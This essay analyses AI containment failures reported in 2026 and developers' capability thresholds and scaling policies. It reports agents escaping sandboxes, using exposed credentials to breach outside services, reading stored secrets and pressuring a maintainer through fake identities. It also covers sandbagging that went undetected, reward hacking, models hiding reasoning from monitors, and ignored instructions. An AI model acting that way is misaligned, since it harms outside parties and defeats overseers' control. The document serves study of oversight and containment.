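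Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is weak evidence of how well a sandbox holds, because those six runs had no closed barrier to get through. The comparison with OpenAI is more useful for judging whether developers can find gaps in advance. Anyone could have discovered Irregular's mistake by trying to open a web page from inside the environment before the first run. To prevent OpenAI's breach in the same way, someone would have had to find flaws that the package server's own developer didn't know about. Yet Irregular's gap stayed open much longer. OpenAI's agents acted conspicuously and crashed a server, while Anthropic's six bad runs were mixed in with about 141,000 ordinary ones.

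### Protection, detection and response

People who design vaults and guarded sites work with three times. The protection time *P* is how long the barriers hold up an intruder. The detection time *D* runs from the start of the attack to the alarm, and the response time *R* runs from the alarm until guards stop the intruder. The site is protected only if

*P* > *D* + *R*.

A safe that takes 30 minutes to drill open is good enough if the alarm sounds within one minute and guards arrive ten minutes later. Without an alarm, the same safe only delays the thief by half an hour. The rule that a barrier must hold for longer than detection and response take helps people argue for partial containment, because it replaces the requirement that a barrier have no gaps with one that a developer can check.

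In the July breach, an agent first reached the internet through the rebuilt server at 00:06 on 8 July, and Hugging Face's systems first disclosed internal credentials at 04:38 on 11 July. If *P* is measured from the first event to the second, it was about 76 and a half hours. OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, so *D*, measured from the same start, was about 276 hours. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert, which made *D* + *R* nearly four times *P*. Detection was far too slow, but the same response time would have been quick enough if the alert had come by about 23:00 on 10 July.

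That calculation flatters OpenAI, however, because it leaves out the warnings before 8 July.

| Warning | Time relative to the breach | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: a team sees agents' messages and forbidden internet access | About 45 days before | No action listed |
| 27 June: alert about scanning inside the network | About 14 days before | Let the test continue |
| 5 July: alert after the server fails | More than 5 days before | Rebuilt the server and resumed tests on 7 July |
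| 19 July: alert about unusual account activity | 8 days after | Began stopping the tests within 6 hours |

Counting from 27 June, OpenAI had detected the problem with two weeks to spare, but it took too long to decide that the problem was serious enough to stop the test. A faster alarm wouldn't have helped much with that. An instruction to stop the test first and investigate afterwards probably would have, though it would have delayed the tests by a few days.

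OpenAI states that the monitoring it has since introduced, which covers models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If so, even a response as slow as the one on 19 July would have finished with over 18 hours to spare. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection of this behaviour after studying this incident, so the incident is an easy case for the monitoring to catch. People would also have had to act on the page, and on 27 June people had looked at fairly clear evidence and let the test run.

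The result also depends on whose breach marks the end of the period being measured. At 08:30 on 9 July, agents ran code in an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. This was about 32 hours after the agents reached the internet and 44 hours before Hugging Face's systems leaked any information. An alarm one day before the Hugging Face breach would have come too late for Modal's customer.

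Agents like these can do a lot in five and a half hours. They kept working after the alert on 19 July. Within two hours and 40 minutes they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, and within four hours they controlled the machine running their container. The response was still incomplete after the tests stopped. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down everything running on the family of models behind the breach, but on 29 July it found one more version still in use.

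The protection time can also shrink from one attempt to the next, so a developer can't safely assume that a barrier will hold as long as it did last time. Agents made their first known attempt on the original package server on 8 May and had a working route to the internet 18 days later. The replacement lasted slightly less than two days. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later agents were taking a hacking test and may have been more capable. But the message board also let them start from what others had learned.

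In Anthropic's incidents there was no barrier, so the only delay was the work the model still had to do once it was outside. Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so somebody watching live would have had a reasonable chance to step in. A review of the transcripts three months later was too late for that.

### Other escapes, by kind of gap

Irregular's wrong setting also affected OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) describes a test in which a model looking for a fictional target found a real website at the matching address, broke in through a basic weakness and used credentials it found there. Two rival developers had the same gap because they shared a supplier. Neither company could have seen this common-cause failure by examining its own sandbox.

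AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had the developers' filters against hacking switched off. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people or services. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to press the project's human maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

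No agent in AISI's test tried to break out of its virtual machine, which protected AISI's other systems but didn't restrict what agents did over the open connection. AISI had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, and ended every run within about an hour. By the rule for guarded sites this was a failure, because nothing held the agents back until the security team responded, and it did no serious harm mainly because a stranger was careful. One of OpenAI's models also picked up an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public, so an escape by one company's agent can make it easier for another company's agent to escape.

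In an earlier OpenAI case, the gap was a flaw in the sandbox itself. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for very long periods, which the company had made available to some staff. OpenAI told the model to post the result of a programming exercise only to the company's internal chat, but the exercise's own instructions said to publish it on GitHub, and the model followed those. Earlier models had given up when they hit the sandbox's barrier, but this one spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and used it to publish the result.

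That sandbox was still as strong as before. It had contained models that stopped trying after a few minutes, but that was little evidence that it would contain one that kept going for an hour. The harm was trivial, but OpenAI couldn't undo it. Although staff closed the post quickly, other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries credited the method.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model, built new tests from the failures and restored limited access. This is the example from 2026 that best supports learning from use, because OpenAI limited the model to a few people, watched it and found a fault that its tests had missed, and the consequences were tolerable. OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the day it discovered its part in the Hugging Face breach. The same approach had worked much less well in the research environment, where staff had seen the early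 failures and carried on.

Other agents misused services they were allowed to reach. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* describes several in which models uploaded files to public hosting sites without asking the user. In one, agents did this to pass a workbook to each other, despite an instruction to use only local files. In another of the six cases, the package server was used again, this time to swap answers between training tasks that were supposed to be separate. The earliest case dated from the previous October. Not all six were containment failures. One model, for example, invented missing data, which no sandbox would prevent.

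Outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode. The gap was that the agents had permission to write to outside websites, which is easy to overlook if a developer thinks of web access mainly as a way to read.

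In another incident, an agent called ROME, from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, opened hidden outgoing connections during training and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency.

Unknown software flaws account for the most impressive of these escapes but only some of the total. Wrong settings, shared credentials, late updates and overly broad permissions caused much of the damage, and a developer can check for all of them before a run. OpenAI's breach required both kinds of weakness. Agents got out through unknown flaws, then used passwords that people had left exposed to help them get into Hugging Face.

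### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and Anthropic did so for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. The changes the companies made during these pauses affect all three times in the rule.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, with separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and around the whole group of machines, so that barriers hold longer. It also removed the package server from the test environment. This repair is more convincing than the one it made on 5 July because it removes the escape path itself rather than another flaw along it. OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to attack its research systems regularly, so that it finds gaps sooner.

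OpenAI's new response rules address what went wrong on 27 June. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, it pages staff at any hour, and if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also defining who may halt a test and working on a way to end one automatically if nobody answers the page.

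Pausing an agent about an hour after the alarm would have been fast enough for every breach in July. That delay would leave less margin against an agent like the one that found a hole in its sandbox within an hour, unless the monitors detected the search near its beginning. Automatic termination would help more against such an agent than a faster human response.

Anthropic had already carried out a large security programme in the spring, redirecting about 150 product engineers and blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the programme left a gap in evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. For these, Anthropic had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. Strengthening the main clusters did not close a path that ran through a contractor.

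Anthropic has since built a classifier that screens for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now agree to certain practices. By default, their tests should have no connection except to the model, and they should confirm this before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to escape under close supervision, preferably inside a second sandbox. They should also check that each task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for ways around it.

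One new practice, which takes no extra work, is to tell a model in its prompt not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no internet access. Being told falsely that it had no access gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as fictional.

AISI will now require a specific justification for giving agents internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. Monitors don't catch everything, and a model's mistaken reasoning can sometimes mislead them.

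Most of these measures existed in some form before July. Network isolation, least privilege and configuration checks are standard advice, so a developer could have adopted them without knowing anything about the next model. The incidents therefore don't support waiting to see what a new model can do before taking ordinary precautions. The case for learning from experience is stronger for the stranger behaviour that OpenAI hadn't planned for, such as agents in separate runs leaving one another notes.

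### Containment or values

People disagree about what kind of failure the escapes were. In Anthropic's case, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the chain of companies that build and run evaluations rather than four separate models. A TechRadar journalist argues that OpenAI's agents did what their designers built them to do, because the company had pushed them to solve a test and they cheated to solve it. On this view, talk of models going rogue distracts from bad engineering.

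OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and also blames its own security controls. Some critics think even this makes the problem sound too ordinary. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software from its public products, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. That is encouraging for those products, but it also means the models' good behaviour depended heavily on instructions that the July tests didn't include.

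In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It now attributes Claude's behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of a task and a bias towards interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

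The main evidence comes from rerunning the models from points within the original transcripts. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw individual pieces of the evidence without the history were much more likely to recognise a real system. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had understood that its target was real but assumed it was allowed to attack. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it wasn't allowed to.

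The research model that stopped the attack by itself continued it in most reruns, so the stop that looked like good news in July may have been luck.

Training seems to be part of the cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems more severely than Anthropic's ordinary models did. This fits OpenAI's finding that rewarded shortcuts became more common during training. But Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for what Mythos 5 did, and a simulation is only a rough guide to behaviour on the real internet.

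Both sides of the dispute are partly right, because each breach required an open path and a model that would take it. Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. AISI's test shows how well a model's values restrain it when the path is open. Agents stayed within bounds in 112 of the 122 runs, but Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and developers run such tests thousands of times.

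The models' values mostly determine how much harm containment has to prevent. A developer can correct a network setting in a day, but not a model's willingness to cause harm. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a seriously harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the rate is still much too high for a developer to rely on the model's restraint if somebody leaves the connection open again.

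## Whether a dangerous capability is recognised in time

A capability threshold protects people only if someone sees a model approaching it early enough to prepare, and developers have done this inconsistently. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had not classified any model as Critical in hacking. It first did so about seven weeks later, for a different model.

### Why developers notice late

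Developers test at intervals, and models can improve a great deal between tests. OpenAI measures hacking skill partly with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% on these in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The second model specialised in programming, which probably explains part of the jump. Still, a developer that tested every three months and set its threshold at 50% would have seen one result well below the threshold and the next well above it.

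Company-wide reviews can be even less frequent. Anthropic's current policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026. At that rate, a developer could train several new models between reports.

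Tests can understate what a model can do, for instance when it stops early or runs out of tokens. A capable model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. A low score from such a model is therefore weaker evidence that it lacks a capability than the same score from an older one. The finding isn't evidence that Astra hid anything in its own safety tests, and OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

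High scores can be ambiguous too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but a perfect score doesn't show how far the model's ability exceeds what the test can measure. OpenAI also worried that the training data had contained some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

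Harder tests take effort to build, and models may outgrow them too. METR often measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which they succeed half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR researcher, describes agents completing some very well-specified software projects that would take a person weeks or months. Their measured time horizons had suggested they were less capable. The post predicts that METR's evaluators might struggle to create tasks long enough to measure the agents' true time horizon.

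Testers sometimes look for the wrong sign of a dangerous capability. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could do all the work itself. A developer that waits for a model able to replace every researcher may miss that acceleration. METR also thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing.

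The last difficulty is that someone has to run a model to find out what it can do, and the test itself can exercise the dangerous capability. While OpenAI was testing Astra on the V8 flaws, the model discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In another test, it built a web page that broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. These results helped OpenAI classify the model.

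Even a careful developer may learn about a capability only from its customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that it might not discover emergent capabilities until after deployment.

### Claude Opus 4 and the benefit of the doubt

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections of its third safety level, ASL-3, before it had established that the model needed them. ASL-3 concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require ASL-3, but expected that one of its next models might. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company therefore started work on the safeguards in advance.

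Classifiers screened what users asked and what the model answered, and blocked a narrow range of dangerous weapons information. Anthropic protected the weights with more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access. It also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that store the weights, to give staff more time to notice and stop a theft.

Anthropic's policy made it easier to act early because the stricter standard applied both to models that had crossed the threshold and to any that the company had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. Testers could clearly rule out the risk for every earlier model but not for Opus 4, according to the announcement, which the reference site Longterm Wiki reproduces. That uncertainty was enough to require protection, so Anthropic could act before establishing whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.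 It could remove the safeguards later if further tests showed that the model was less capable than it feared.

Of the recent decisions, this is the best example of recognising a hazard in time, but the conditions were favourable. Anthropic controlled the release date. If it had been wrong about the hazard, it would have used some extra computing power and blocked some harmless questions. It also knew how to build the safeguards, which only had to stop attackers less capable than states. Because the safeguards were activated at release, the decision is better evidence about protecting the public than about protecting a model during training and internal use.

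### Astra, from suspicion to release

In August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded overnight that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its Astra model. It announced this the next day, 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on one of its own models because of hacking risks.

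| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's conclusion about Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | None announced | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that fell short of new controls; required monitoring whenever Astra used tools |
| 18 August | Could not rule out Critical | Still had many Astra workloads and its largest planned training run on hold |
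| 28 August | Could not rule out Critical | Restarted a large training run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Critical | Judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Critical | Released the model, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted |

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the Critical level during development as well as before release. One criticism is that OpenAI didn't follow this requirement, because it discovered the capability first and brought much of the work up to standard afterwards. The facts largely support this criticism. OpenAI acknowledged that before the July breach its monitoring did not cover every training run or every use of a model with tools. On 7 August it had to pause some Astra work that fell short of the new controls, so that work had presumably been going on with weaker ones, and by then the model may already have been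 Critical.

OpenAI also had no written standard for Critical safeguards, and was still defining some of its new security requirements in August, when it had a model that might need them. Yet it had received a fairly clear warning in February, when it released the first model it treated as High in hacking, the level below Critical. About six months passed before it couldn't rule out Critical, and it could have used that time to write the standard and start building the safeguards.

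In OpenAI's defence, it acted on the suspicion without waiting for confirmation, which took another 25 days. It had also begun hardening its research systems before 7 August, though in response to the Hugging Face breach rather than a threshold test.

The criticism is much weaker when applied to the release. OpenAI had spent most of August strengthening and testing the safeguards, so releasing the model two days after confirming that it was Critical was less hasty than it looks. Astra now refused 91.5% of the disguised hacking requests in one set of tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release. The safeguards for users were therefore in place before the release, but OpenAI relied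 largely on its own judgement to decide whether they were strong enough.

### The model that was not Critical

OpenAI's public statements about Astra don't give a classification for the research prototype behind most of the July breach. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, and that Astra was the first it had designated Critical. In July, therefore, OpenAI had either classified the prototype as High or lower or not formally classified it at all.

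It's debatable whether that was a mistake. A model can qualify as Critical by carrying out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. The July agents, whose only goal was to solve a test, came close to that. But exposed passwords helped them, and it isn't clear that Hugging Face counts as well defended. The High level, which covers automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, also fairly describes what happened.

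If High was the right classification, recognising the capability sooner wouldn't have prevented the breach, because the framework stops development only at the higher level, Critical. At High, the framework already required security controls during development, and OpenAI's controls had gaps. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products, which it wasn't using in the research environment, would have prevented the incident.

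A capability level also doesn't measure how willing a model is to attack. OpenAI turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a trap, in which a model could either solve its assigned task or attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, tried to reach those systems in 56% of tests when it ran without its production safeguards, while Astra, rated Critical, never did. Astra's result is a little less reassuring because the model is also better at keeping incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. Astra could do more harm if it did attack, but a developer that chose which models to monitor by capability level alone would have paid less attention to Sol, which was more likely to try.

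### A threshold that Anthropic met by expecting to meet it

Anthropic has a threshold for how much AI speeds up its own research. Past that point, new dangerous abilities may arrive faster than people can prepare for them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways of reaching the threshold. A model could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace at which models improve could double, so that the company makes two years of normal progress in one.

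A doubling counts only if AI could plausibly account for a substantial part of it, since a company can also speed up by hiring people or buying computers. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic's policy uses the words "observe or expect", so it can apply before the doubling happens.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met, in documents it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. That judgement covered only one model, so it is compatible with a declaration about where the research is heading.

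The argument for relying on expectations is that the measurements come late. Researchers make an improvement, train a model with it and then test the model, so faster progress shows up in test scores only after the work that caused it. Anthropic warned in its first filing, on 26 October, that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

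The dispute over Anthropic's August risk report shows how little a precise threshold helps when the measurement is rough. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed. No available method is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, Anthropic's declaration came almost four months late, even though the policy allowed it to act on expectations.

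Declaring a threshold early also does little good if nothing definite follows. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy describes plans for this stage, including recording all critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. But the filing doesn't give the size or date of the expected acceleration, or identify the models that would bring it. Outsiders have no way to check this forecast, although they could in principle check a test result.

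### Half the warning time

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff examined internal data and held about 15 interviews at Anthropic. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

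Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) describes the best objection to METR's conclusion, which comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. One of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually produce a one-time jump. Allowing for that, Ord gets a speed-up of only about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details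 could help others go faster. This may be true, but without those details outsiders can't check Shlegeris's reply and have only METR's word for the stronger evidence.

If models improve twice as fast, any warning margin lasts half as long. Across the range that METR considers plausible, a margin of six months at the old pace would last between two and about four and a half months, and on Ord's figure it would last a little over four. Some safeguards take much longer than that to build. If one took seven and a half months, as Anthropic's method for finding jailbreaks did, a developer that tested every three months would need a margin of ten and a half months. At double speed, that equals 21 months of progress at the old pace.

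The change in pace is also hard to detect while it is happening. After a year of faster progress, METR's confidence interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8. A company that set its margin in October 2025 based on the pace of the previous year and a half would have lost about half its warning time long before it could be confident of the loss.

METR's estimate covers tasks with clear right answers, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Much of hacking is closer to the tasks METR covered, since an attack on software either works or doesn't. The estimate is therefore probably a better guide to the risk of escapes than to skills such as persuading staff. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, but it wasn't confident about that.

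### Acting before anyone is sure

One remedy is to act on forecasts, and this can work. After the jump in its capture-the-flag scores in late 2025, OpenAI warned that some of its coming models might reach High in hacking, and it released the first such model in February 2026. But forecasters underestimated the pace of research itself. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Overestimating progress makes a developer pay for safeguards early, while underestimating it can leave the developer without them. It therefore makes sense to prepare earlier when a forecast warns of danger, but not to delay preparations when a forecast is reassuring.

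A wider margin protects against bad forecasts without requiring better ones. To be safe at the top of METR's range, a developer would need three times the margin that was enough at the old pace. It would also have to pay for safeguards much earlier. The extra margin helps only if the developer uses the time, as OpenAI's six months between High and Critical show.

Testing during training gives developers results sooner, especially if they test intermediate versions of a model as well as the finished one. But safeguards still take just as long to prepare, and good tests also take time. OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm Astra's level. Quick, frequent tests are therefore most useful when a developer has agreed to act as soon as it can't rule a capability out, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did.

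The remaining option is to contain every new model as if it were dangerous until tests show otherwise. This seems the best remedy for the sandbox, the network and the weights, because protection then doesn't depend on anyone recognising the capability. It would have covered the July prototype however it was classified. OpenAI has partly adopted this approach. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it applies its strictest security to all hacking-related work, not only to Astra.

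Strict containment slows research, including safety work. When OpenAI tightened its controls in August, it had to move research into the new environments one workload at a time, and it moved safety and alignment research first to minimise the disruption to that work. Strict containment also can't continue unchanged after release, because customers want to use the abilities that make the model dangerous. At that stage a developer still has to judge what the model can do, and it is better to follow Anthropic's 2025 rule, under which doubt was enough to require stronger safeguards, than to wait for proof.

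## Whether a developer can wait for containment while others do not

If a cautious company halts until its barriers are ready, a less cautious one may build the same capability first and run it behind weaker barriers, leaving the hazard less well contained. Every developer might prefer that all of them wait, but any developer that waits alone falls behind.

This argument is easy to overstate. Suppose a careful developer has a 2% chance of a serious escape each year and a careless rival has a 6% chance. The chance of at least one escape is then about 8%, and it falls to 6% if the careful developer halts. Halting increases the overall risk only if it raises the rival's risk by more than about two percentage points. That could happen if customers and staff move to the rival, or if the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the strongest models.

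Whether a developer can wait also depends on how long the wait is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a few months at most usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company with a lead of that size has ample time to check whether its sandbox has an open internet connection, and OpenAI had time to stop some training for two weeks after the July breach. But RAND expected protection of model weights against the most capable states to take years, far longer than any developer's lead. Competition is therefore a much weaker excuse for missing basic precautions than for missing the most expensive barriers.

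### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the measures were late. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes an exception in the 2023 version. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

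The second version, from October 2024, made it easier for Anthropic to lower its safeguards. Anthropic might do so if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

The reasoning was that Anthropic would add little risk once a rival had created the hazard. This makes sense for misuse, because a criminal turned away by one company can go to another, but much less for escapes, because a second developer running dangerous agents in a poor sandbox adds another chance of a breach.

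On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards late at a threshold | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No commitment to pause |
| Protecting weights from state attackers (RAND level 4) | Required at a later safety level | Recommended for the industry |
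| Written case that risks from automated research are acceptable | Required of Anthropic | A "strong argument" recommended for the industry |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Overall risk reports every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

Under its old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax these if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

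The new policy doesn't mention hacking, which the old one listed as a capability under assessment. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The timing was unfortunate, because an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system during a test the month before the change, though Anthropic didn't discover this until August.

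The version history published by Anthropic (2026) lists three more revisions by the end of May, none of which restored the commitment to pause. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of the risk reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

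### Karnofsky's case for the change

Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments before joining Anthropic, led the rewrite. He argued that the old rule gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Admitting it would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or a pause, so people assessing the model were under pressure to find that it had not crossed. This is a serious problem for any threshold policy, because the policy works only if people are willing to report a crossing when they would suffer the consequences.

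Karnofsky also thought Anthropic couldn't meet the later requirements in time. Its leaders thought models might well reach the next thresholds within about two years. He saw no way to secure the weights against state attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either while its rivals carried on.

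One reply is that a pause might persuade governments to act. Karnofsky doubted this because developers often cannot show from their tests whether the risk is low or high. In biology, for example, Anthropic (2026) reports that the company's models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models had appeared by the time it finished. A company that paused on such evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm.

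More generally, he argued that binding commitments are hard to write well years ahead, and that a bad one can divert staff from more useful safety work. He still wanted companies to set public goals, because the old policy had pushed Anthropic to build better classifiers against misuse.

The argument about incentives is the strongest of these. Anthropic's declaration in November that it had met its threshold for automated research gives this argument some support, because the company made the declaration early, based on expectations, when doing so no longer threatened a pause. But removing the threat of a pause, though it makes honest reporting easier, doesn't supply the missing safeguard. A company that writes its own risk reports also has a commercial reason to conclude that the risk is low.

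### Whether it was ever a commitment

Critics reply that a rule was never a commitment if its author can rewrite it. In his response to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's earlier reply to a complaint that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger said the conditions were "very clear" and accused the person complaining of not having read the policy. Another critic, Oliver Habryka, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

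Hubinger's defence is that he was describing where the lines were, not promising that they would never move. The policy had always allowed for revisions. Mowshowitz thinks this overlooks that some people had accepted Anthropic's work on frontier models, or chosen careers, because they believed the company would stop if it couldn't make the next model safe. He expects the reversal to make later promises between companies, or between companies and governments, harder to believe.

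Neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka says Anthropic should have paused just because it had promised to. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought people should hold the company to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the rule.

The policy did lead Anthropic to build and activate its stronger safeguards in May 2025, a burden the company could bear, so "never a commitment" goes slightly too far. But the policy did not hold when the next set of safeguards looked likely to make the company lose its competitive position, which is when outsiders most needed it to hold.

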